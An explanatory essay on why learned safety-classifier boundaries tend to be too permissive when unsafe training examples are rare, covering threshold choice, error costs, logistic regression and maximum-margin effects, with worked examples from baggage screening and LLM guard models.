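# Where learned boundaries between safe and unsafe fall when unsafe examples are rare

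## What does it mean for a safety boundary to be too permissive?

A safety classifier is a program that accepts some inputs and refuses others. Banks use them to screen card payments, online platforms to screen posts and chatbot requests, and robot builders to screen planned movements. Developers usually fit the boundary between safe and unsafe to labelled examples, which typically include thousands of safe inputs and only a handful of unsafe ones. A common worry is that a boundary learned from such data lets too much through, but whether it does depends on what "too much" means.

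At an airport checkpoint, software gives the X-ray image of each bag a *score*, a number that is higher the more the image resembles that of a bag with a weapon in it. An officer opens every bag whose score is above a fixed value, the *threshold*. Here, a bag with a weapon is an *unsafe example*, and opening a bag counts as refusing it. The *miss rate* is the share of unsafe bags that go through unopened, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless bags that the officer opens. *Prevalence* is the share of all bags that are unsafe. It can differ a great deal between the training data, where staff can pack any number of test weapons, and the bags that passengers bring to the checkpoint. If every possible image is a point in a large space, the threshold divides that space in two, and the *boundary* is where the decision changes from accept to refuse.

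Raising the threshold makes the boundary more *permissive*, so the officer opens fewer bags and misses more weapons. Lowering it makes the boundary more *conservative*. (Psychologists who study detection use "conservative" in the opposite sense, for an observer who rarely raises the alarm.) Both words are comparative, so calling a boundary too permissive is meaningful only if we specify the boundary it should have matched.

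### Three boundaries to compare with

The accuracy-optimal boundary makes the fewest total errors, counting a miss and a false alarm equally. Most software is designed to find this boundary by default. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that standard learning algorithms maximise accuracy, which in effect means refusing an input only when it is more likely unsafe than safe. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) makes explicit the underlying assumption that all errors are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, this assumption would treat a wrongful imprisonment as exactly as bad as a wrongful release.

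The cost-optimal boundary minimises expected cost, given how common unsafe inputs are in use and the cost of each kind of error. If correct decisions cost nothing, the filter should refuse an input when its probability of being unsafe exceeds C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss), where C_fa is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. *From Data to Decision* (2025) applies this cut-off to a failure detector for optical networks, where an undetected failure can be critical. If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1%, so the filter should refuse even inputs that are almost 99% likely to be safe. Banks have good reason to refuse payments that are probably legitimate. In Elkan's illustrative figures, refusing a card payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is not, while approving it loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns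 2% if it is not. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, and a $20 payment only once it passes about 34%.

Real products do not always consider how severe a harm would be. The Gemini API, through which developers use Google's models, has adjustable filters that block content based on the probability of harm, not its severity. Google's *Safety settings* page illustrates the difference with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". A filter might rate the first as more likely to be unsafe, although the second describes a worse injury. Google's cloud platform, by contrast, uses both probability and severity scores by default, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

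The last reference is the true boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, regardless of how serious an error would be or how often each kind of input occurs. A bag either contains a weapon or doesn't, but whether a text is unsafe depends on a policy, and policies differ. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models, which screen chatbot requests and replies and can label a text "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. The Qwen team compared two settings by F1, a common measure that combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unsafe inputs caught. On a strict benchmark called Aegis, the largest model scored 91.4 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 76.0 when they counted as safe. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark the order reversed, with scores of 68.8 and 81.3 respectively. The model was the same in all four cases, but the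 treatment of borderline prompts and the policy behind the benchmark's labels differed.

Engineers who want to refuse everything unsafe often have only the unsafe examples they know about to set the boundary with. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets two thresholds for each of its guard classifiers, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. One maximizes the sum of the accuracies on the two classes. The other, "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score of any of the 100 harmful texts, so it catches all of them but could still miss other harmful texts.

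If the inputs hold enough information to tell safe from unsafe perfectly, the references agree, because a boundary along the true edge makes no errors and the weight given to each kind of error doesn't matter. The references can disagree when the classes overlap, for example because a hairdryer can look like a gun on an X-ray.

### A worked example

Suppose the scores of harmless bags follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of unsafe bags follow N(3,1). One bag in a hundred is unsafe, which is more than at real airports, where the figure is well below 1%. Assume also that the designer knows both curves exactly and doesn't have to estimate them from examples.

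Where should the threshold t go? Call the distance between the two means m, here 3, and nudge t slightly to the right. The nudge saves some false alarms, in proportion to the height of the safe curve at t, and adds some misses, in proportion to the height of the unsafe curve. At the best threshold the saving and the loss balance:

C_fa × p_safe × exp(−t²/2) = C_miss × p_unsafe × exp(−(t − m)²/2)

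Here p_safe and p_unsafe are the shares of safe and unsafe bags in use. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

t = m/2 + ln(C_fa p_safe / (C_miss p_unsafe)) / m

This is a standard result of signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Landy derives a slightly more general form in *Signal Detection Theory* and notes that prevalence and the harm from each kind of error enter as separate terms that add. Landy illustrates the tension with a baggage screener, for whom the rarity of bombs favors a high threshold and the harm from missing one favors a low threshold.

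With equal costs, the logarithm is ln 99, about 4.6, and the threshold is 1.5 + 4.6/3, or about 3.03. That is slightly above the average score of an unsafe bag, so about 51% of weapons go through. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the costs cancel the prevalence exactly, the logarithm is zero and the threshold falls to 1.5, halfway between the means. Both error rates are then about 6.7%. Per 100,000 bags, of which 1,000 are unsafe:

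| Policy | Threshold | Weapons missed | False alarms | Total errors | Cost, if a miss costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open nothing | none | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Accuracy-optimal | 3.03 | 513 | 120 | 633 | about 50,900 |
| Best F1 | 2.77 | 411 | 273 | 684 | about 41,000 |
| Cost-optimal | 1.5 | 67 | 6,614 | 6,681 | about 13,200 |

The scanner threshold that maximizes accuracy is 99.4% accurate, but it misses half the weapons. A boundary can therefore maximize accuracy and still be much too permissive for safety. This can happen without any estimation error, so more data will not fix it.

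The scanner misses even more weapons when the scores separate less well. With m = 1 instead of 3, the accuracy-optimal threshold is about 5.1, and the scanner catches roughly one weapon in 50,000. Drummond and Holte, in *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, use curves like these to make the general point that under severe imbalance even the best possible classifier barely beats one that accepts everything. If the rare events do serious harm, they argue, users must tolerate many false alarms. In the last row of the table, about seven of every eight bags the officer opens are harmless.

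Switching to another popular metric, such as F1, still involves choosing how to weigh misses against false alarms. The threshold in the F1 row still lets 41% of weapons through, because maximising F1 here treats a miss as only about twice as bad as a false alarm. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) finds that the thresholds that maximise F1 and related metrics rise as events get rarer, with the largest jumps at a prevalence of 0.1%. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter for chatbot prompts, reports its best F1, 0.971, at a threshold of 0.60, and warns that this threshold is not necessarily the one that lets the fewest harmful answers through at a tolerable rate of refusals.

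One metric, balanced accuracy, is highest in the cost-optimal row. It is the average of the accuracy on safe inputs and the accuracy on unsafe ones, and it peaks when the probability cut-off equals the prevalence, here 1%. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) tested this on TabPFN, a modern pre-trained classifier. In its example, the best cut-off followed the prevalence as it moved between 5% and 50%. But balanced accuracy is the right target only if the ratio of safe to unsafe inputs, here 99 to 1, matches how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and it may not.

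By the same formula, going from equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples to two safe ones for each unsafe one moves the accuracy-optimal threshold from 1.5 to 1.73 and raises the miss rate from 6.7% to about 10%. The Qwen team observed a shift in that direction when doubling the proportion of safe examples led their guard to pass borderline texts it had previously called unsafe. This evidence is thin because it comes from a remark about preliminary experiments, and the team contradicts it a few lines later by describing models trained on extra safe examples as the *strict* ones.

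### What learning adds

Nobody knows the two curves in practice. A developer has a sample, and the sample can misplace the boundary in further ways.

A safety boundary can be too permissive because the region it marks as unsafe is too small. Weiss (2012), in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning*, separates relative rarity from absolute rarity. Learning from 10,000 unsafe examples among a million safe ones is a very different problem from learning from 10 among 1,000, although the ratio is the same. He draws the true unsafe region as a solid rectangle and the learned one as a dashed rectangle inside it. With half the training examples, the dashed rectangle covers about 70% of the true region instead of 90%. These percentages are illustrative, not measured, but experiments support the distinction. *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* (2011) varied the class ratio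 for support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as they can from the nearest examples of either class. Imbalance alone did almost no harm when the training set was large, but it did harm when the set was small. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) also considers the number of input dimensions, and treats a problem's difficulty as depending jointly on that number, the imbalance and how well the classes separate.

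A sample can also lack whole kinds of unsafe case. The software learns nothing about ceramic knives from a thousand training bags with guns in them. Weiss describes a study on artificial data in which some rare kinds were missing from the training set once it shrank below a certain size. Errors on the rare kinds then rose, while errors on the common kinds stayed at zero.

Some unsafe cases are labeled "safe" because nobody opened the bag or disputed the payment. These errors also affect rare kinds of unsafe cases the most. If a learner needs two examples to form a rule and one of the only two is mislabeled, it never forms the rule.

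When unsafe examples are rare, maximising accuracy produces a higher error rate on them than on safe examples, even if nothing is misestimated. The idealised scanner, set for accuracy at ten harmless bags per unsafe one, misses 23% of weapons and raises false alarms on 1.2% of harmless bags, a roughly twentyfold gap. Weiss reports that, among 26 data sets, those with five to ten common examples per rare one had error rates more than ten times as high on the rare class as on the common class. Such a gap does not by itself show that scarce data moved the boundary.

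### Offset error and shape error

Each bag can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper, with its horizontal position showing the density of the densest object in the bag and its height showing that object's size. Metal weapons are towards the right, harmless bags are in the middle and on the left, and the true edge is a vertical line between them. If the score is density alone, every threshold is also a vertical line, and changing the threshold moves the line left or right. If the learned line is two centimetres to the right of the true edge, some weapons fall between the two lines and are missed, but moving the learned line back catches them. An error that can be corrected by changing the threshold is called an *offset error*.

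Plastic explosives are not very dense, so they form a small cluster on the left of the sheet, among the laptops and folded jumpers. A vertical line can put them on the unsafe side only by putting nearly every bag there too. This is a *shape error*, which moving the threshold can't fix. Fixing it takes a different score, which usually means different data. Shape errors tend to occur when the data is missing some kinds of unsafe case. Wrong labels scattered evenly over the unsafe cases mostly produce offset, since they lower every estimated probability by the same factor, but wrong labels concentrated on one kind make the boundary miss that kind. Small samples can produce offset or shape errors.

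Human screeners show almost pure offset. In a simulated baggage task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity shifted people's thresholds by a very large 1.8 standard deviations but had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from clutter. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported the most extreme results. The shift was larger when people were told after each trial whether they had been right. Whether it is an *error* depends, again, on the reference. The shift is in the right direction for maximizing accuracy, but in the wrong direction given the harm a missed bomb would do.

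Language models can fail in a similar way. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. Yet a harmfulness score computed from the models' internal activations ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 85% of the time in most languages. Harmful requests scored lower in the languages with little training text, so a threshold fitted to the languages with plenty was too high for them. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold. Moving it cannot fix every error, because the score still ranks some pairs of requests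 in the wrong order fairly often.

To tell whether a boundary is too permissive because of its offset or its shape, a developer has to vary the threshold and test it on unsafe examples that are hard enough for the miss rate to change. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, harmful prompts from the AdvBench benchmark scored so high that almost none got an answer over a wide range of thresholds. A developer who tested on those prompts alone could set the threshold much too high and see no change in the miss rate.

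## Why do few unsafe examples move a fitted boundary toward them?

Ten unsafe examples show much less of their score distribution than ten thousand safe examples show of theirs. How much this moves the boundary depends on the learning method. Scarcity moves the boundary a lot if the method places it using the examples closest to the other class, and has a subtler effect if the method uses averages.

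### Small samples have short tails

Suppose safe scores follow N(0,1) and unsafe scores follow N(6,1), so the classes barely overlap. The training set has 10,000 safe examples and 10 unsafe ones. The learner puts the threshold halfway between the highest safe score and the lowest unsafe score, as a support vector machine does with a single score when the two samples don't overlap.

The more draws someone takes from a bell curve, the further the most extreme one tends to be from the mean:

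| Number of draws | Average distance from the mean to the highest draw |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

The highest safe score is about 3.85 on average, the lowest unsafe score is about 6 − 1.54 = 4.46, and the midpoint is about 4.16. With ten examples of each class, the midpoint would average 3. Moving the midpoint from 3 to about 4.16 raises the miss rate from 0.13% to about 3.3%.

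*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) gives this argument informally for political scientists who study wars and coups. The lowest value in a sample is never below the lowest value in the population, so the near edge of the rare class looks further away than it is. *Handling Inter-class and Intra-class Imbalance in Class-imbalanced Learning* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2021) adds that the distance a sample's extreme values extend grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the sample's size. More unsafe examples therefore reduce the shift slowly. With 100 instead of 10, it falls from 1.16 to 0.67, provided the classes are far enough apart to leave a gap.

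If unsafe inputs are as rare in use as in training, the learned threshold of 4.16 is almost exactly the one that makes the fewest errors, which is 6/2 + ln(1,000)/6, or about 4.15. Among a million safe inputs and a thousand unsafe ones, the learned threshold misses about 33 unsafe inputs and raises about 16 false alarms. A threshold of 3 would miss one or two and raise about 1,350 false alarms. But if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 3, and 4.16 is too permissive because its errors are about twelve times as bad in total.

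The close match with the accuracy-optimal threshold is partly luck. The midpoint shifts by 1.16 however far apart the classes are, but the accuracy-optimal threshold shifts less the farther apart they are. If the means are 10 apart, the midpoint is about 6.16 and the accuracy-optimal threshold is 5.69, so the learned boundary is too permissive by both standards. This hardly matters, because the learner misses only about 6 in every 100,000 unsafe inputs.

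When the classes have a sharp edge between them and no overlap, any shift is an error by every standard. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025), in *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class*, work through such a case for a decision tree, a classifier that sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions. Safe inputs are spread evenly between 0 and t, and unsafe ones between t and 1. The tree splits halfway between the nearest opposing examples. From their formula, if k of the n examples are unsafe, the split is on average too far into the unsafe region by

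½ × [(1 − t)/(k + 1) − t/(n − k + 1)]

With five unsafe examples in a hundred and the true edge at 0.5, the tree's average split is about 0.54, which is inside the unsafe region. But if the unsafe region takes up less than about 6% of the range, the average split falls on the safe side and the tree refuses too much, because five examples packed into a tiny region mark its edge more precisely than 95 spread over the rest. So the boundary moves toward whichever class is sparser near the edge, which is usually, but not always, the class with fewer examples.

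### Resampling eighteen points

Liu and colleagues illustrated the effect with a toy data set of 3 rare points and 15 common ones, drawn from two bell curves with means 4 apart. They measured how far the halfway boundary was from the point midway between the true means, and called this distance the bias. Then they rebalanced the data in several ways, ten times each:

| Treatment | Average bias |
|---|---|
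| None | 0.706 |
| Discard common points until the classes are equal | 0.283 |
| Duplicate rare points | 0.706 |
| Interpolate between rare points | 0.706 |
| Discard some common points and duplicate rare ones | 0.346 |
| Duplicate rare points, then add random noise | 0.542 |
| Discard some, duplicate, then add random noise | 0.209 |

Duplicating rare points doesn't produce any that are closer to the common class. Interpolating doesn't either, because the new points lie between existing ones. Discarding common points does work, because it shortens the common class's tail to match the rare class's, but it also makes the boundary erratic. Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes overshot in the other direction. Adding random noise to copies of rare points helps because some copies land closer to the common class than the original did.

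The starting figure of 0.706 comes from a single unlucky draw of eighteen points. Samples of 3 and 15 should produce an average shift of about 0.44. At this class ratio, a learner that maximises accuracy should shift the boundary by ln(5)/4, or 0.40, so more than half of what the experiment counts as bias is correct behaviour for such a learner. The experiment also covers only learners that depend on the nearest points. Duplicating rare examples does move the boundary of a learner that sums errors over the whole training set.

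### When the boundary depends on averages

A learner could instead assume that both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, estimate the two means, and use them to calculate the boundary that maximizes accuracy. In several dimensions this boundary is a flat plane. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* shows that the class ratio enters the plane's equation only as an added constant. Greater imbalance therefore shifts the plane toward the rare class without tilting it.

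Estimating the means adds almost nothing to this shift. King and Zeng point out that the formula divides by the estimated distance between the means, and that the average of a reciprocal is larger than the reciprocal of an average. The estimated threshold is therefore slightly too high on average. But with ten unsafe examples and means 6 apart, the excess is only about 0.003, whereas scarcity moved the midpoint by 1.16.

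Logistic regression, one of the most widely used classifiers, also relies heavily on averages when one class is rare. It models the logarithm of the odds that an input is unsafe as α + βx, where α is the intercept and β the slope. With several input features there is one slope for each, and together they determine which way the boundary faces. King and Zeng showed that the fitted intercept tends to be too low when events are rare, so the estimated probabilities are too low as well. In a simplified case with one feature and a known slope, the bias is roughly

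(p − 0.5) / (n p (1 − p))

where n is the number of examples and p the share that are unsafe. When p is small, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of unsafe examples. The number of safe examples barely matters.

This bias is often small. Phelps and colleagues calculate that in a sample of 500 with ten unsafe examples (2%), it would lower a probability of 50% to 48.8%. Ten unsafe examples among 10,000 safe ones give nearly the same figure. King and Zeng also describe a second error in the same direction, caused by treating the fitted coefficients as if they were known exactly. With ten unsafe examples and only the intercept to estimate, correcting this error would raise an estimate of 1% to about 1.05%. They report simulations in which the two errors together were as large as some effects published in political science, so the problem isn't always negligible. But if a classifier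 misses half of all unsafe inputs, this bias is unlikely to cause many of those misses.

Phelps and colleagues object to the common inference that estimated probabilities for rare events must be too low because they are low. In one simulation they cite, none of a million cases had a true probability above 6%, so even a perfect model would give every case a low probability.

### What logistic regression keeps of the unsafe examples

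Scarcity can do more damage through the slope. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, studied what happens when the number of safe examples grows indefinitely while the unsafe examples stay fixed. The intercept falls without limit, as expected, since unsafe inputs become a vanishing share of the data. The slope usually converges to a finite value that depends on the unsafe examples only through their average.

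During fitting, each example influences the slope in proportion to the gap between its label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and its predicted probability. In balanced data, this gap is small for unsafe examples that already get a high predicted probability, so those with low predicted probabilities have more influence. When unsafe inputs are extremely rare, the predicted probability is near zero everywhere, even at the unsafe examples. The gap is then close to 1 for all of them, so the slope depends on the unsafe examples only through their sum.

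Owen's equation for the limiting slope is

average unsafe example = Σ x exp(βx) / Σ exp(βx)

where the sums run over the safe examples. The right-hand side is an average of the safe examples in which those with higher scores count for more, and β is the slope that brings this average into line with the unsafe one. If safe inputs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², β is simply the distance from μ to the average unsafe example, divided by σ².

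Real data can come close to this limit. In a drug-discovery data set of 29,812 chemical compounds, 608 of them active, Owen replaced all 608 active compounds with a single point at their average. The scores from a model fitted to the changed data had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original scores.

The limit exists only if safe examples surround the average unsafe example on every side and extreme safe values are rare enough. When Owen drew the safe examples from a Cauchy distribution, which produces very extreme values, the slope shrank toward zero as the number of safe examples grew. It was 0.12 with ten safe examples and about 0.00001 with 100,000, at which point the score barely separated safe examples from unsafe ones.

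An average can be a poor summary when unsafe cases come in distant clusters. Suppose safe inputs form a round cloud in two dimensions, centred on zero with standard deviation 1. Nine in ten unsafe examples sit four units to the right, at (4, 0), and the rest sit four units up, at (0, 4). Their average is (3.6, 0.4), and Owen's formula gives the same two numbers as the slopes, so the score depends almost entirely on horizontal position. To refuse the smaller cluster, the filter would need a threshold so low that it also refused about a third of all safe inputs. A diagonal line could separate both clusters from most safe inputs while refusing only about 0.2% of them, so the error is in the boundary's shape.

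If the smaller cluster is instead four units to the left, directly opposite the larger one, its members score lower than almost every safe input. The plastic explosives on the airport sheet were in a similar position. No straight line can handle this case well, however many examples there are. Owen suggests looking for clusters among the rare examples and fitting a separate regression to each, which works only if every cluster has enough examples for someone to notice it.

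### Other losses, other limits

A *loss* is the penalty for errors that a learner minimises during training, and some losses preserve more information about the unsafe examples than logistic regression does. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (Glasserman and Li, 2021) extends Owen's result to a broad family of losses. The limit depends on how quickly the weight on an unsafe example grows as its score falls. If the weight grows more slowly than exponentially, the limit is the same as for logistic regression. If it grows exponentially, as with AdaBoost's loss, the limit depends on where every unsafe example lies, and those with the lowest scores affect it most.

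For the two clusters at right angles, their equation for the AdaBoost loss gives slopes of about 4.5 and 3.5 instead of 3.6 and 0.4. The filter can then refuse both clusters while refusing about 0.7% of safe inputs instead of a third. However, a single safe input mislabelled as unsafe could also get a very large weight.

Glasserman and Li prove that the logistic limit is the best classifier when the unsafe distribution is, of all those with the observed average, the hardest to tell from the safe inputs. They call this classifier "conservative", meaning that it tends not to put inputs in the rare class, which makes a safety filter permissive. In numerical tests and on mortgage defaults, losses with faster-growing weights did better when the aim was to catch nearly all rare cases, but worse when the aim was to avoid false alarms.

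This problem remains even with plenty of unsafe examples if the safe ones outnumber them heavily enough. In *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) fitted straight boundaries to 200 rare points, which are enough to fit a line, and 200,000 common ones. The line from cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression uses, did not depend on how the rare points were spread, whereas the line from an exponential loss did. In another of their simulations, with 500 common points for every rare one, focal loss produced the same line as cross-entropy, although engineers often choose it for imbalanced data because it gives more weight to hard examples.

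### How much the slope varies

Even where the slope is right on average, it can be far off in any one data set. Runge (2017), in *The Limit Imbalanced Logistic Regression by Binary Predictors*, simulated logistic regressions with five yes-or-no features and looked at one slope whose true value was 0.25. With 10,000 examples split equally between the classes, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.09. With 142 common examples for every rare one, and so about 70 rare examples, the standard deviation was 0.63, though the average estimate was only about 0.02 from the true value. With a spread that wide, roughly one data set in three would give the slope the wrong sign, so the model would treat a sign of danger as a sign of safety.

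The safe examples can also be too few, even when there are thousands of them. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, calculated how far the slope strays from Owen's limit when the safe sample is large but finite. If safe inputs follow N(0,1) and the average unsafe example is z standard deviations away, the variance of the slope is about

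exp(z²) × (z² + 1) / N

where N is the number of safe examples. The variance grows so fast because the limit depends on the few safe examples that lie out near the unsafe ones. At z = 3, reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 takes about 8 million safe examples by this formula. (Goldman and Zhang themselves say roughly 100 million, which doesn't follow from it.) At z = 6, as in the first example of this section, no realistic sample is large enough. The two samples usually don't overlap there at all, and logistic regression then has no finite solution, a situation that is normal for high-dimensional models.

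This variation has no consistent direction, unlike the shift from short tails. It can make a boundary too permissive for some unsafe inputs and too conservative for others, and retraining on a new sample could reverse which inputs are affected in which way.

### Few in total, or few of a kind

The short-tail shift and the intercept bias both shrink as unsafe examples accumulate. Owen's limit depends on the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, so adding safe examples can move a fit toward it. Even a large set of examples can lack whole kinds of unsafe case, such as the ceramic knives at the airport.

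Weiss's *Mining with Rarity* describes a data set for spotting oil slicks in satellite images, in which 41 of 937 images contain a slick. Suppose one kind of slick makes up 5% of all slicks. A sample of 41 would contain none of that kind about 12% of the time, and at most one about 39% of the time. Larger samples can still miss rarer kinds. A thousand unsafe examples have a 37% chance of including none of a kind that makes up one in a thousand.

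A learner given only a few examples of some kind must treat them as either a pattern or noise. Weiss notes that, with equal class sizes, a rule must cover at least seven training examples, all of one class, to pass a 99% significance test. Learners that require such a test drop rules that cover fewer examples, which can include rules for real but rare kinds. Keeping every small rule is also risky. In the most thorough study that Weiss cites, covering thirty real data sets, the vast majority of errors came from rules that covered few training examples.

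Weiss also notes that when a branch of a decision tree covers no training data, most tree learners give it the label of the most common class. In a safety filter that label is "safe", so the filter accepts inputs unlike anything in its training data. Of the mechanisms in this section, this one most clearly makes the filter permissive. Moving the threshold does little to fix it, because the filter has no evidence for ranking such inputs.

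### A phrase with two meanings

Researchers often write that a classifier is "biased towards the minority class", but they can mean opposite things. In *Striking the Right Balance with Uncertainty*, Khan, Hayat and colleagues (2019) mean that the boundary has moved toward the rare class, which leaves that class a smaller region, so the classifier misses more of its examples. Liu and colleagues also use the phrase this way, but elsewhere in the same paper they call poor performance on the rare class "majority bias".

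In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024), Phelps and colleagues found that decision trees can predict the rare class too often, the reverse of what the usual account of rare classes predicts. They studied trees that keep splitting until every branch contains only one class, as the trees in a random forest often do. Using simulated data, they compared the trees' average predicted probability of the rare class with the true one. The ratio was 1.001 when the classes were nearly balanced and as high as 1.233 when they were not, which means the trees overestimated how common the rare class was by up to 23%.

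## What changes when the model can fit every training example?

Modern classifiers often separate their safe and unsafe training examples perfectly, in which case logistic regression has no finite solution. An engineer takes a large network that someone else has trained, uses it to turn each image or text into several hundred or several thousand numbers, called *features*, and fits only a linear layer on top. Each feature is one dimension. With at least as many dimensions as training examples, some flat boundary almost always separates the classes, even if the labels are random. With fewer dimensions than examples, separation is easier when one class is rare, because the boundary only has to cut off a few points.

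Many boundaries separate such data, and they treat new inputs differently. The training method determines which of them the engineer ends up with.

### Why training tends to the widest gap

The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the example's score, counted as positive if the example is on the correct side of the boundary. This loss falls as m grows but never reaches zero. Once a boundary separates the data, scaling up all the weights always lowers the loss, so gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, makes them grow without limit.

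Each example's influence on the boundary shrinks roughly as exp(−m). If two examples start with m = 1 and m = 2, these values become 10 and 20 after the weights grow tenfold, and the first example then has about 22,000 times as much influence as the second. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary matter, and the boundary approaches the one with the widest gap on both sides. This is the *maximum-margin* boundary, which a support vector machine computes directly.

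### Training scores and new scores

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, worked out where this boundary falls when one class is rare. In their model, safe inputs form a round cloud centred on −μ and unsafe inputs form one centred on +μ, both with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The length |μ| is the signal strength. The number of examples n and the number of dimensions d are both large, in a fixed ratio. Three numbers then describe the learned boundary:

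- ρ, the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one (1 would be perfect);
- b, the offset, which is zero when the boundary is midway between the classes;
- κ, the margin.

The filter refuses an input if its score is above zero. New unsafe inputs have scores that follow a bell curve centred on ρ|μ| + b, and new safe inputs have scores centred on −ρ|μ| + b. The error rates are therefore

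miss rate = Φ(−ρ|μ| − b), false alarm rate = Φ(−ρ|μ| + b)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. When unsafe examples are the rarer class, b is negative, so the miss rate is the higher of the two.

Training scores follow the same curves as scores on new examples, except at the margin κ. Any training example that would have fallen on the wrong side of the boundary, or closer to it than κ, sits exactly at κ instead.

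The pile-up comes from the part of the learned direction that is wrong. That part matches accidental noise in the training examples, which pushes them to the correct side but doesn't help classify new inputs. The average squared push cannot exceed (1 − ρ²)d/n, which Lyu and colleagues call a "budget". If only 15% of the examples are unsafe, pushing them a long way adds little to the average. The widest margin therefore comes from a boundary close to the unsafe class, with many unsafe training examples pushed clear of it. In high dimensions the fit chooses the score itself, so this effect differs from the shift that a small sample's sparse tail can cause along a single fixed score.

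In their main simulation, Lyu and colleagues used 10,000 examples, 4,000 dimensions, a signal strength of 1.75 and a rare class that made up 15% of the examples. The boundary made no training errors, and more than half of the rare training examples lay at the margin. According to their equations, about 61% of the rare examples and 18% of the common ones lie there. For new inputs, the equations give a miss rate of about 25% and a false alarm rate of 3%.

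They looked for the same pattern in three real data sets, fitting a linear classifier to each:

| Data | Examples | Dimensions | Rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of immune cell, described by gene activity | 953 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Photos of dogs and deer | 555 | 512 | 10% (deer) |
| Film reviews | 6,377 | 768 | 2% (negative) |

In all three, the training scores looked like bell curves cut off at the margin, and accuracy on new examples was lower for the rare class. These results support the account of how scores behave, but they don't test the formula for the miss rate, which assumes equally round clouds.

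### Is the offset wrong, or the direction?

The equations also show how much of the miss rate comes from each source. The table below uses the simulation's sample size, dimensions and signal strength, and varies the share of unsafe examples. It assumes unsafe inputs are as common in use as in training.

| Unsafe share | ρ | Misses, learned boundary | Misses, learned direction with the most accurate offset | Misses, most accurate boundary of all |
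|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 4% |
| 15% | 0.72 | 25% | 28% | 10% |
| 2% | 0.56 | 88% | 85% | 26% |

The learned boundary has almost exactly the offset that minimises total errors for its direction. At 15% it is even slightly conservative. It misses much more than the best boundary because its direction is wrong, which is a shape error.

Rarity only partly explains the error in the learned direction. Even with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the direction is about 41 degrees off, because there are only two and a half examples per dimension. The error rises to 44 degrees when 15% of the examples are unsafe, and to 56 degrees at 2%, which leaves 200 unsafe examples.

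If misses do more harm than false alarms, the offset is wrong too. Suppose 15% of inputs are unsafe and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. With the best threshold along the learned direction, the model misses 0.8% of unsafe inputs and refuses 45% of safe ones. Along the true direction, it would miss 0.5% and refuse 18%. The developer can therefore lower the miss rate by moving the threshold, but the error in the learned direction leads to more false alarms.

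### Margin rebalancing

A common remedy is to demand a wider margin on the unsafe side than on the safe side. Call the ratio of the two margins τ. Lyu and colleagues prove that changing τ leaves the direction exactly as it was and changes only the offset:

new offset = b + κ(τ − 1)/(τ + 1)

Changing τ moves the boundary within the gap between the same nearest examples. In the 15% simulation, a ratio of about 4.4 would bring both error rates to 10%. With the true direction, both would be 4%, which no choice of τ can achieve. The error that remains after rebalancing also grows as the unsafe class gets rarer.

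The threshold can move only so far, because the fraction (τ − 1)/(τ + 1) never reaches 1. In the same simulation, even with an enormous ratio, the model would still miss about 5% of unsafe inputs and refuse 18% of safe ones. If missing an unsafe input is 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the best threshold lies past the nearest safe training examples, beyond this limit. A developer can still reach it by moving the threshold after training.

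Lyu and colleagues choose τ to minimise the unweighted average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the same as maximising balanced accuracy. This average doesn't account for how bad each error is in a particular deployment. If 15% of inputs are unsafe, it is the right measure only when a miss is about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

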